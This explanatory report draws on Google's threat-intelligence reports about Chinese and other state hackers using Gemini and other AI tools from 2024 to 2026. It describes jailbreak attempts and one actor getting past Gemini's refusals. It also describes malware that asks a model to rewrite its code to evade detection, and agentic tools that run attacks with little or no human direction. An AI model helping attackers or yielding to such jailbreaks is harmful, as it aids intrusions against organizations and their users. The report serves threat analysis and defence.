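# Google's reports on Chinese state hackers' use of Gemini

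## How does Google know that Chinese state hackers use Gemini?

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes how government-backed hackers, including more than 20 groups that Google links to China, used Gemini, the company's AI assistant. Its main conclusion is that Gemini made the hackers more productive, helping them do familiar tasks faster or in greater volume, but that Google saw no sign of novel capabilities, meaning things attackers could not do, or had not been seen doing, before they had AI.

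Google released the report on January 29, 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) covered it the same day. The report came from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which investigates hackers who threaten Google, its users and its customers. GTIG combines two older teams, Google's Threat Analysis Group and the intelligence team of Mandiant, a security firm that organizations call in after a break-in and that Google bought in 2022. Mandiant's casework becomes important in the later reports.

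The first report covers two kinds of users. Some belong to advanced persistent threat (APT) groups, which are government-backed hacking groups, often numbered, as in APT41, that spy on networks or damage them. Others run information operations, which are coordinated, deceptive attempts to influence an online audience, for example through invented personas. Google matched the topics of the APT groups' prompts to stages of the attack lifecycle, the sequence of steps in an intrusion. Google's version has seven stages, from researching a target to achieving the intruder's goal, such as taking data out of the network.

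### From a known hacker to a prompt

GTIG starts with hackers it already tracks, then looks for their prompts. It tracks them as part of its ordinary defensive work, using what it calls "a wide variety of technical signals". Google does not list these signals, but in this field they usually include the servers and domain names that a group reuses, its malware, and the accounts from which it has operated.

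GTIG can track a group for years before AI is involved. Google's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes UNC2814, a suspected Chinese espionage group that GTIG has followed since 2017 and that has a long record of breaking into governments and telecommunications companies. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the group was using Gemini to look for flaws in routers and other embedded devices.

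Second, GTIG matches its signals to activity on Google's services. Gemini runs on Google's own infrastructure, so anyone who uses it leaves records with Google. A connection to Gemini from a server that GTIG had already tied to an APT group would be an obvious candidate for a match, though Google gives no worked example.

Google studies the prompts only after the match. It describes this third step as a mix of analyst review and analysis with the help of a language model, but does not say how the work was divided or how often a person checked the model's analysis.

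For the first report, GTIG applied the method to the Gemini web application, the chat page open to the public. The report doesn't date its "period of analysis", but a Google spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* that the research took place over the course of 2024.

Prompts can also help Google track hackers. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the first follow-up report, describes an Iranian group that asked Gemini for help with a script. The script exposed the address of the group's control server and an encryption key, and Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. In cases like this, Google also disables the accounts and passes what it learned to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, which adjusts the model to refuse similar requests.

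### Why the user matters more than the prompt

Google would have learned little from most of the Chinese groups' prompts alone. It likened their use of Gemini to that of "an IT admin seeking to streamline, troubleshoot, or automate their tasks". An intruder who has just got into a company's network has many of the same tasks as the administrator who looks after it, and runs into the same error messages.

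One Chinese group wanted help with impacket, a Python toolkit for working with network protocols that has many legitimate users. Google called the purpose malicious because of what it knew about the group. In November 2025, Google similarly said that a China-linked actor's questions about exploiting software would have been benign coming from a genuine contestant in a security competition. A filter that checks only the text of a prompt cannot distinguish hackers from legitimate users who ask the same questions.

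GTIG could sometimes check its interpretation of a prompt against separate evidence. A North Korean group asked Gemini about a range of companies and organizations, including some that the group had already targeted with phishing and malware in campaigns that Google had detected and stopped. This is about the strongest kind of evidence in the first report, because Google found the prompts and the attacks independently of each other.

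Even when Google knows who a user is, it can't always tell what they are trying to do. A Chinese group pasted disassembled code into Gemini and asked it to convert the code back into readable Python, and Google says the objective is unclear. Russian groups used Gemini only a little, and most of their use looked benign to Google. State hackers presumably ask ordinary questions too, so the number of groups that used Gemini doesn't show how many used it in an attack.

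The method can show that particular hackers already known to Google used Gemini, and roughly what they used it for. This was useful in early 2025 because much of the discussion of AI and hacking still relied on laboratory studies of what attackers might do. The method provides no information about hackers whom Google has not identified, or those who use another company's model instead.

### What a group name means

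All of this evidence is about groups, and what counts as a group depends partly on how Google sorts the activity it tracks. GTIG usually first labels new activity as an UNC ("uncategorized") cluster, which means that Google tracks it as one actor but has not yet assigned it to a named group. UNC2814 kept such a label for years.

In July 2026 Google began replacing the numbers with two-word names, starting with several dozen of the most active groups. GTIG set out the scheme in Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). The second word gives the group's origin or type. "Castle" stands for China, so APT41 is now Spire Castle, APT27 is Shore Castle and UNC2814 is Dark Castle. Clusters at an early stage of investigation keep the UNC prefix. Four of the six reports on AI misuse predate the change and use the older names.

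GTIG needed a single scheme because Mandiant and the Threat Analysis Group had each kept their own, with different group names. Google also warns that one company's groups rarely match another's exactly, since no two companies see the same activity. Another firm could group the same events differently and reach a different total from Google's figure of more than 20 Chinese groups. Google does not explain how, in January 2025, it counted a group that both of its teams had been following.

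Google also varies how it words the link to China. In the first report, it calls groups "PRC-backed" (PRC stands for People's Republic of China), which means it is claiming state support, but it does not give its grounds for each group. In later reports, it often uses "China-nexus" or "PRC-nexus" for activity that it links to China. These labels alone do not identify the ministry, military unit or contractor that directed the work, if any did.

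### What the first report leaves out

Google gives counts of groups and some percentages, but never the total number of accounts or prompts. Besides the Chinese groups, it found more than ten Iranian APT groups using Gemini, nine North Korean and three Russian. One Iranian group, APT42, accounted for over 30% of use by that country's APT groups, and one pro-China influence network, Dragonbridge, accounted for about three quarters of use by Chinese information operations. The "more than 20" Chinese groups could be a few dozen people who each tried Gemini for an afternoon, or a large workforce that used it every day. Google says only that use was heaviest from Iran and China, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese use grew from one report to the next.

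Google also does not grade its confidence when it links a Gemini user to a Chinese group. Intelligence analysts commonly mark a judgment as low, moderate or high confidence, but GTIG does this only once in the first report, for a forecast that North Korean hackers will stay interested in AI. In later reports it calls some actors "suspected", which gives readers a little information about its confidence.

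Google has a fair reason for keeping some of this secret, since hackers who learned which signals exposed them would change their behavior. But outsiders therefore have to trust Google's matching. They also have to trust its conclusion, drawn from the same unpublished records, that Gemini's safeguards blocked whatever would have made the attackers more capable. Google has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

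The most consequential gap is that GTIG looked for "novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques" without explaining how it decided what counted as novel. A technique might be new to the world, or only new to the group that uses it. Fortune (2025) took the finding in the first sense, reporting that Google had not seen hackers use AI to discover new flaws in code or devise unprecedented kinds of attack. A group could learn a great deal from Gemini without doing either.

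Google has not used "capability" in one consistent sense. In the November 2025 report, GTIG described a suspected China-nexus actor who used Gemini to work on unfamiliar cloud systems, and filed the case under productivity. In the same report, it called an Iranian group's move from public tools to custom malware, which the group had researched with Gemini, "an evolution in the group's capability". Both were attempting something new to them, so the line between a productivity gain and a novel capability depends a good deal on GTIG's judgment in each case.

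Finally, Google can see from its records what code Gemini returned, but it needs other evidence to learn whether anyone ran the code and whether it worked. In May 2026, Google acknowledged a similar gap for information operations. It had seen their operators ask for articles and other material, but had not found the results in circulation. GTIG also inferred the productivity gains rather than measuring how much time anyone saved.

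### Six reports, and a wider net

Google has published five follow-up reports, all in the series *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The first came out in November 2025. The other four came out in 2026, in February (Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026)), May (the edition with the UNC2814 case), September and November.

| Date | Title | Scope or evidence that Google names |
|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2025 | *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* | Use of the Gemini web application |
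| November 5, 2025 | *Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools* | The "broader threat landscape" |
| February 12, 2026 | *Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use* | Activity in the last quarter of 2025 |
| May 11, 2026 | *Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access* | Mandiant's incident response, Gemini, and GTIG's own research |
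| September 8, 2026 | *From Prompting to Autonomy* | Gemini and non-Google tools |
| November 16, 2026 | *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* | Gemini and non-Google tools |

GTIG has come to use more kinds of evidence since its first report, which looked at what known hackers typed into Gemini. By November 2025 it was also analyzing malware, including a program that a Russian APT group had used against Ukraine. That program sent requests to Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For the September 2026 report, according to CyberInsider, GTIG drew on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, its own tracking of hackers and the defenses built into Google's platforms.

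Gemini's records show Google how someone used AI, but Google has to infer why. In incident response, the work of reconstructing a break-in from what the intruder left behind, the intent is clear enough, and investigators have to infer whether AI was involved. In May 2026 Google described criminals who had prepared an attack on a zero-day, a software flaw that is unknown to the vendor when attackers exploit it. GTIG did not believe that they had used Gemini, but it had "high confidence" that they had used some AI model, because the code was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score. This inference from the code's style is reasonable, but a record of the prompts would have been better evidence.

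Traces of this kind may be easier to find when attackers use agentic tools, in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps with little human direction. GTIG's November 2026 report describes such an attack by Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026) writes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that GTIG found the tools were fast at the expense of stealth and left conspicuous forensic traces.

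The broader scope of the later reports makes them more informative but harder to compare with the first. Sandra Joyce, the vice president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, wrote about the 2025 findings that up to January, hackers had used Gemini mostly for productivity gains, and that now they were experimenting with new AI-enabled malware in active operations. Her description of the earlier period is about Gemini, while her description of the later one includes malware that relied on other companies' models. Some of the difference surely reflects a change in what hackers do, but some may come from GTIG looking in places that its first report did not cover.

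## What did Chinese groups do with Gemini in 2024?

Of the four countries for which Google published a count, China had the most hacking groups using Gemini in 2024. Iran had fewer groups, but they used it more.

| Country | APT groups using Gemini | Information operation groups using Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| China | Over 20 | 3 |
| Iran | Over 10 | 8 |
| North Korea | 9 | No figure given |
| Russia | 3 | 4 |

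SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* gives a minimum total, because Google found government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries using Gemini. Iran accounted for the largest share of their use with about half as many groups as China, so the average Iranian group must have used Gemini much more than the average Chinese one. Iran also accounted for three quarters of all use by influence operators, and China and Russia accounted for the rest.

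Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) analyzed over 12,000 attempts, catalogued by GTIG, to use AI in cyberattacks. This is the nearest thing to a figure for total volume, but the paper doesn't specify how many attempts came from China, or whether an attempt means a single prompt or a whole conversation. Its examples also include work by criminals and influence operators.

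### Research, scripts and explanations

Several Chinese groups used Gemini to research likely targets. According to Google, they asked about the US military and US-based IT companies, looked for the internet address ranges of US government networks, and tried to make sense of public information about people who work in US intelligence. They also wanted the domain names of targets in eight countries, mostly government agencies. IT companies attract spies because they often have access to their customers' systems.

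Other requests were for scripts and commands. One group asked for code to read Windows event logs on other computers over the network. These logs record events such as logins, which can help an administrator trace a fault or show an intruder who works on a machine. Another group asked for commands to manage Active Directory, the Microsoft system many organizations use to control accounts and permissions.

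Chinese hackers also asked Gemini to explain unfamiliar technology. One group wanted to understand Nebula Graph, a database for linked records, and later asked for solutions to "visibility challenges" in TLS 1.3, a standard for encrypting internet traffic. Encryption hides the contents of traffic from companies monitoring their own networks and from anyone trying to intercept someone else's traffic. Google does not say what the group was working on. Another group asked for help understanding a malicious script, which suggests that it had not written the script itself.

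### Help after a break-in

Many of the scripting requests appeared to concern networks that the hackers had already entered. The group that asked about event logs also wanted to install an add-in for Microsoft Outlook on every computer in a network without the users noticing, make the network trust a certificate the group had created, and find the administrators' computers. Together, these questions look like an attempt to take control of an organization's network and stay there, although any one of them could have come from a company's help desk.

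Other groups asked how to record passwords on a system that manages virtual machines, and how to upload large files to Microsoft's cloud storage. One group had trouble with garbled Chinese characters in a file-sharing program.

Google based its comparison with an IT administrator on these requests. It added that the same work could help an intruder move from one computer to others, gain higher permissions, take data out, and avoid detection. The comparison describes the kind of work well but may make it sound less serious than it was, since an administrator has permission to be in the network.

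### Two failed attempts

Google reports two notable failures by Chinese groups. In the first, a group asked Gemini to help reverse engineer Carbon Black, a security product that watches computers for signs of an intruder. The group wanted to know how the product's server components check that it is working and authenticate connections. This was probably the most ambitious Chinese request in the report, because knowing how such a product works could help an intruder avoid or interfere with it.

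Google says that the attempt was unsuccessful, but not whether Gemini refused or tried and failed. A refusal would depend on Google's safeguards, but if Gemini tried and failed, a more capable later model might succeed.

The second failure was by APT41, a Chinese group that has carried out both espionage and crime for profit. The group asked Gemini about the systems it runs on, including its network address and configuration. Gemini replied with general information that was already public. The attempt seems crude, because a chatbot would not normally have such details.

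### Dragonbridge and influence work

The three Chinese influence groups used Gemini mainly for general research. By Google's figures, Dragonbridge accounted for three-quarters of their activity and less than a fifth of all use by influence operators. The Chinese groups asked about Taiwanese politicians and their attitudes to China, US politics, foreign press coverage of China, and the features of different social media platforms. Dragonbridge had Gemini write articles or other content in a handful of cases. The Chinese groups' requests also included one for a profile of a presumably fictitious media company.

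Dragonbridge had been using other AI tools for longer. In late 2022 Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, found the network promoting two videos with AI-generated news presenters from an invented outlet called Wolf News. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* traces the presenters to Synthesia, a British company that sells AI video for marketing and training. Graphika's analysts at first took them for paid actors, but the scripts were full of grammatical errors and none of the videos Graphika identified had more than 300 views. Graphika thought the main benefit to the network was fast, cheap production, with subscriptions starting at $30 a month.

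Dragonbridge later used the technique on a much larger scale. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it posted thousands of YouTube videos and comments promoting a false "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Some of the videos had AI-generated news hosts. *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024) reports that almost no real viewers engaged with the posts. The network also drew little interest in 2023. Google disabled more than 57,000 of its YouTube channels that year, and 80% of them had no subscribers. Of the more than 900,000 videos Google suspended, 30% had no views.

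Google removes these channels when it finds them, so the low numbers partly reflect its own enforcement. But Mandiant found that a small part of the campaign on other platforms, mostly on X, got more engagement from people who appeared to be real. Butler says those accounts posed as US residents, copied posts from real users and used AI-generated images, so it is hard to say how much the AI contributed. Overall, Dragonbridge seems to have struggled because few people wanted to watch its videos, and making more of them did not help.

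### Google's argument for "no novel capabilities"

Google concluded that Gemini had made the hackers more productive but given them no novel capabilities, based on three observations. First, according to what GTIG told TechTarget, the hackers were researching "existing and previously published techniques", and any software flaws they asked about were already public. Second, Gemini helped with simple coding and explanations but refused more elaborate or openly malicious requests. Third, the hackers failed to get around these refusals. They copied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, from public websites and made small changes to them.

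Other companies reported similar findings. According to SC Media, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported the year before that state hackers were making limited, experimental use of ChatGPT. Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point told TechTarget that his team still had not seen AI create sophisticated or novel malware.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the technology's abilities more directly. They tried an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges from a private collection, and it solved 11. On challenges that required it to exploit software flaws, it succeeded about 6% of the time. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Google released the model in December 2024, so the hackers would have been using older models for most of the year.

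There is good evidence that Gemini did not give anyone new attacks in 2024, but weaker evidence that its safeguards work. Google saw only a handful of low-effort attempts to defeat them, and none that were "original or persistent". In one case, a hacking group whose country Google does not name asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, and abandoned the session when Gemini refused. This shows that Gemini could withstand low-effort attempts, but is little evidence that it could withstand determined ones. Google (2025) later reported that some users had got past its refusals.

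Hackers also had less need to defeat the safeguards than Google's argument implies. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, agreed with Google's overall findings but told TechTarget that hackers were easily getting code that was not malicious in itself. She cited the Chinese request about event logs. *Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Atlantic Council think tank's DFRLab in Washington, had found a year earlier that the same difficulty arises in many phases of an attack.

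### Does familiar help matter?

Some Chinese groups rely heavily on ordinary system administration in their attacks. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, published by the Australian government's cybersecurity center (ASD's ACSC) with agencies from allied countries, describes one such group, Volt Typhoon. The group's "hallmark" is living off the land, which means using the legitimate tools already in a network instead of bringing in malware that defenders might notice. A hacker who works this way needs to know how to administer the victim's systems, and Gemini was able to help with that.

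Hackers can also be very successful without novel techniques. A joint advisory from security agencies in several countries, IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), describes a campaign that overlaps with the group often called Salt Typhoon. The data the hackers took from telecommunications companies could help Chinese intelligence services track people's communications and movements. They were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, according to *China state-sponsored actors target networks globally*, from New Zealand's cybersecurity center (NCSC-NZ). Investigators had not seen them use a zero-day. Google's account of Gemini use doesn't mention Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, so these cases don't show that AI helped with any intrusion.

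Google says AI lets hackers "move faster and at higher volume". For skilled hackers, it compares AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that security testers use to simulate attacks and that real attackers also use. It says AI also helps less skilled hackers learn, build tools and adopt existing techniques more quickly. The comparison is apt but not very reassuring, because the toolkits became important to attackers by making known techniques easy to repeat, even for groups that had never used them.

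Two months after the first report, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google distinguished "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. They argued that the main risk from advanced AI was that it could drastically reduce the time, money or rare skills that some stages of an attack had required.

To find those stages, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the resources needed to repeat parts of 13 famous attacks without AI. On average, preparing the malware and other tools took about 36% of the total and researching the target 19%. Setting up lasting access to the network took only 3%, and controlling the compromised machines 6%. Rodriguez and colleagues put the Outlook and event-log requests under these last two stages. By these estimates, much of the help Chinese groups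 sought after a break-in would have saved them little, and help with researching targets could have saved them more. But the experts estimated the effort for a typical Google security specialist, and a hacker who did not know Windows networks well might have spent much longer on the later stages.

The Gemini report doesn't measure how much time Gemini saved the Chinese groups, so it can't show how much the help mattered. It also names no victims of the groups' Gemini-assisted work and doesn't say whether the Outlook add-in, for example, ever reached a computer.

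A later case suggests how higher volume can help a capable group, though the AI model used is unknown. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses SilkParasite, a group that spies on governments in Central Asia and that the security company Bitdefender links to China with medium confidence. The group had seven families of remote-access malware, and the code contained signs of AI assistance, such as leftover test functions. Two of the families had the same overall design in different programming languages, as if the group had given an AI model one specification and had it write the program twice. Uren thinks SilkParasite was doing the same disciplined work as before, only more of it. Having so many separate tools makes the group harder to track, and it loses less when a security company exposes one.

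## How did the findings change by November 2026?

In 2024, Chinese groups mostly asked Gemini for help with single tasks. By late 2026, some were trying to build tools that would automate much of an attack. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Google also reported several firsts in hackers' use of AI, including an attack that ran from start to finish without a person directing it, but it attributed none of these firsts to a Chinese group.

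| Report | Main development, and who was behind it | What Chinese groups did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Malware that queries a language model in a live operation (Russia's APT28) | Got help with phishing, coding and unfamiliar cloud systems |
| February 2026 | No breakthrough by any government-backed group | Studied the weaknesses of US targets and researched people in Pakistan |
| May 2026 | Zero-day exploit developed with AI (criminals) | Looked for flaws in routers and ran agentic tools against a Japanese firm |
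| September 2026 | Mass theft of credentials by AI agents in under six hours (criminals) | Probably ran an AI model inside breached cloud systems |
| November 2026 | First fully automated attack (Russian-speaking hackers, tied to no state) | Worked on an automated attack framework |

### Malware that queries a model

In November 2025, Google announced a shift to malware that uses AI while it runs. Most malware carries its instructions inside it, but some of the programs Google found sent requests to a language model and acted on the replies. These programs can change their code or behavior as they run, which makes them harder for antivirus software to recognize.

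Google's state-backed example was the Russian program that APT28 used against Ukraine to collect documents and information about victims' computers. Google had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation. But the model's commands were simple enough for any malware author to write in advance, and the program stole nothing that older malware could not have stolen. The author of another program, PROMPTFLUX, wanted Gemini to keep rewriting the program's code to avoid detection. Google judged PROMPTFLUX unfinished and unable to break into anything, and thought its file names suggested that criminals were behind it.

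The Chinese cases in the same report look much more like those from 2024. Google filed the suspected China-nexus actor's work on unfamiliar cloud systems under productivity. That actor used Gemini at several stages of an intrusion, from researching targets to taking data out. It already had temporary credentials, presumably a victim's, for Amazon's cloud service and wanted to know how to use them. This is firmer evidence of a live intrusion than Google gave for most of the Chinese cases in its first report.

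Google describes another China-linked actor, which asked Gemini to find flaws in a system the actor had already compromised. Gemini refused, but the actor got past the refusal and received information that could help exploit the system. It then used the same approach to get help with phishing and with tools for controlling web servers. Google had argued in January that its safeguards helped explain why hackers had gained no new capabilities, and this case weakens that argument. APT41 also sought coding help.

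### Frequent use, but no breakthrough

In its February 2026 report, which covers the last three months of 2025, Google said it had not yet seen government-backed hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". This is a weaker claim than the one from January 2025, when Google said it had seen no novel capabilities, because a group could learn to do something new and useful without fundamentally altering the threat landscape.

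APT31, a group based in China, used Gemini to analyze the weaknesses of specific targets in the United States and plan how to test them. Google does not name the targets or say whether APT31 later attacked them.

UNC795, also based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and develop tools for its intrusions. Gemini refused the requests that broke Google's rules, but the group kept using it for others. UNC795 also tried to build an AI tool for auditing code, which Google took as a sign of interest in agentic tools. Hackers who were probably part of APT41 used Gemini to explain publicly available tools, troubleshoot problems and translate code.

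Google said it now had a better understanding of how the use of Gemini led to real attacks, but the link was still weak in the Chinese cases. The group Temp.HEX used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on individuals, including some in Pakistan, and on separatist organizations in various countries. Google saw no attack that followed directly from this research, though the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. The link was much clearer for UNC6418, a cluster that Google has not tied to any country. It used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of the accounts.

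Influence operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. Google found no evidence that any of them had successfully automated a campaign.

### The first zero-day developed with AI

*Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in late April 2026 Sandra Joyce was still saying that fully agentic mass attacks had not been widely observed. Two weeks later, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI.

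Criminals had planned to use the exploit in a mass attack. It let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The flaw came from a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Ordinary scanning software tends to miss such errors because it mostly looks for crashes and unsafe handling of data. Google says language models are better at finding these logic errors because they can compare what the code does with what its developer seems to have intended. Google worked with the tool's maker on the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

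This is the clearest change from 2024, when hackers had asked Gemini only about flaws that were already public. It is consistent with what Google had said about state-backed groups' use of Gemini, since the attackers were criminals and probably used another model. But it shows that by May 2026, AI had done more than help attackers do familiar things faster.

Chinese groups were also looking for flaws. One of them, UNC2814, had run a campaign with targets in dozens of countries, which Google and its partners disrupted in February. The group used Gemini to study routers and programs that businesses use to exchange files, but Google doesn't say whether it found a flaw it could use. The best evidence of large-scale research concerned North Korea's APT45, which sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check that exploits for them worked.

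APT27, another Chinese group, used Gemini to speed up work on a tool that was probably for managing a relay network. Such a network makes an attacker's traffic harder to trace by passing it through a chain of other devices. Google inferred the purpose from the tool's design, which sent traffic through three devices, while a commercial privacy service normally uses one. The tool also supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices, whose traffic can look as if it comes from someone's home. A competent programmer could have written it without AI, so Gemini's help still counts as a productivity gain. But APT27 could reuse the tool in many operations, which makes the help more valuable than an answer to a single question.

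In the report's most significant Chinese case, a suspected China-linked actor used two agentic tools, Hexstrike and Strix, to attack a Japanese technology firm and a prominent cybersecurity platform in East Asia. One tool recorded what it found about the target and used that to choose the next step, while the other looked for flaws and checked that they were real. Google thought this pointed to a future in which attackers could search many targets with little human oversight.

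Three months earlier, Google had written that it had no evidence of autonomous agents being used in real attacks. APT31 had mentioned Hexstrike to Gemini in late 2025, but Google's account leaves it unclear whether the group had tried the tool. By May, at least one suspected Chinese actor had gone from showing interest in such tools to using them. Google does not say whether the attacker broke into either target, or which language model ran the tools.

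### AI inside breached networks

The main case in September 2026 was again criminal. An attacker broke into an organization's cloud system and used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials from other organizations, all in less than six hours. According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers thought the agents' speed and independence mattered more than the techniques, which were not new. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for tampering with open-source software. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes the attacker only as financially motivated.

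John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told The Hacker News it was now safe to assume that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If he is right, counting the Chinese groups that use AI, as the first report did, is now much less informative than describing what they use it for.

APT24, which Google now calls Ravine Castle, used Gemini at every stage of its attacks. SecurityWeek reports that the group also used it to generate political propaganda and research how to pass leaked data anonymously to journalists and social media influencers. Google's first report had treated hacking groups and influence operators as separate kinds of user, but APT24 did both. Basin Castle, another China-nexus group, used language models to profile important targets, write and translate phishing messages, create malware and solve problems after a break-in. Most of this resembles the requests from 2024,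 although writing custom malware goes further than the simple scripts Google described then.

By September, Google suspected that UNC6508, a China-nexus group, had set up an AI model inside cloud systems it had broken into. The group has spent years spying on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. According to CyberScoop's coverage of an earlier Google report, it went undetected in some networks for more than a year, and Google thinks the known victims are probably only a fraction of the total.

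The model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. This helped the group because the victim paid for the computing power and no AI company could see the prompts. If more Chinese groups do the same, Gemini's records will capture less of their AI use.

The evidence for this case is weaker than some headlines suggest. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) presents this as an established practice of hackers linked to China, while The Hacker News says only that Google suspects one group, UNC6508, of doing it. Google was more definite about the group's interest in AI. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, it wrote that UNC6508 "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", including open models, and that the group was studying weaknesses in AI models.

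Two other Chinese groups, which IT Brief Australia describes as separate, were trying to automate their attacks. One used Gemini to design an agent to observe a target's network, decide what to do and carry out the early steps of an intrusion. According to SiliconANGLE, the group got no further than trying to build the agent, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. The other group was experimenting with AI coding tools to build a system that would break into networks and continue working once inside. News accounts of the report do not say whether that system worked.

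### An attack with no human in the loop

In September, GTIG had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system to find zero-days and exploit them against real targets, according to CyberInsider. In November, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack carried out by AI from start to finish. On the same day, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post promoting its AI security products, said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

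The operation centered on a system that Google's researchers named "exploit_agent". Otto explains that it watched for security fixes in widely used software, worked out the flaw from each fix, wrote an exploit and launched it. It used several AI agents and a mix of models, some running on the attackers' own machines. Data on one of the attackers' servers suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

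This is an important change, but the system, as Otto describes it, attacked flaws that vendors had just fixed, targeting users who might not have installed the update. It did not need to discover zero-days, so it was less advanced than what GTIG said in September it had not seen. Still, it leaves organizations less time to install updates.

Google identified the hackers as Russian-speaking from comments in the code, but did not tie them to a named group or to any state. The comments show what language the developers wrote in, but not where they lived or whom they worked for.

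The Chinese case in the same report was less advanced. Otto writes that a China-nexus group was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. He does not say whether the group had used it or whether it was one of the two from September. He also reports that Google saw freely available attack frameworks used against a US aerospace organization and organizations across Asia. Otto does not say who was responsible, and although Chinese spies could plausibly choose these targets, the targets alone are not enough to tell.

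Google also counted more zero-days in use. Otto gives an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August. AI may well have contributed, but the totals cover all attackers and do not show how many of the flaws were found with AI. August could also have been an unusual month. Much of what attackers produce with AI is still poor. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

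### What changed in Chinese activity?

The largest change among Chinese groups was in what they tried to build. In the first report, they wanted scripts, explanations and help with errors. From late 2025, they also worked on systems that would do a series of tasks for them, starting with UNC795's code-auditing tool. But Google has described only one case in which a suspected Chinese actor ran agentic tools against real targets, the attack on the Japanese firm and the East Asian platform. The other projects were attempts or work in progress.

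That case may be an exception to the finding of no novel capabilities. Google had not previously reported agents that chose their own steps against a real target, but the agents probably did not make anything newly possible, because skilled hackers can search for flaws by hand. Nothing else Google has reported about Chinese groups is as close to being an exception.

Attackers in general changed more, and the conclusion of January 2025 is out of date for them. Within a year, Google went from announcing malware that queried a language model to describing an attack that needed no human direction. Criminals or hackers with no known link to a state were behind the main developments of May, September and November 2026, and they appear to have relied partly or wholly on models other than Gemini.

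The difference between Chinese groups and other attackers may be smaller than it appears in Google's reports. Criminals who attack thousands of organizations in a few hours are easy to notice, but spies who want to stay in a network for years have good reason to avoid fast, conspicuous tools or to hide them well. Google's reports are also only part of the record. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a largely automated Chinese espionage campaign.

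## Do the reports show whether the United States or China is ahead?

Google's reports do not show whether the United States or China is ahead in AI-enabled hacking. They describe how foreign hackers and criminals use AI, but do not describe any American operations. Google and others have nonetheless presented the findings alongside claims about the AI race since the day the first report came out.

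### Who has used the reports to compare the two countries?

On January 29, 2025, Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google, wrote that the new findings meant defenders were "still ahead" of attackers, at least for now. He then wrote that the United States had "a narrow lead" in AI, and asked for trade and export policies that would help American firms "outcompete China and its national champions". He based the claim of an American lead on American companies' research spending, not on hackers' use of Gemini. Google's *AI and security* (2025), which introduced the day's publications, also began from the claim that America "currently leads in the AI race".

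Volz and McMillan, in the Wall Street Journal, and Lazzaro (2025), in *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks*, mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek when covering Google's findings. DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that seemed to match leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. Lazzaro did not use the findings to rank the two countries. Volz and McMillan added that China, like Iran, Russia and North Korea, has generally denied American hacking allegations, which is a standing position rather than a reply to Google's evidence.

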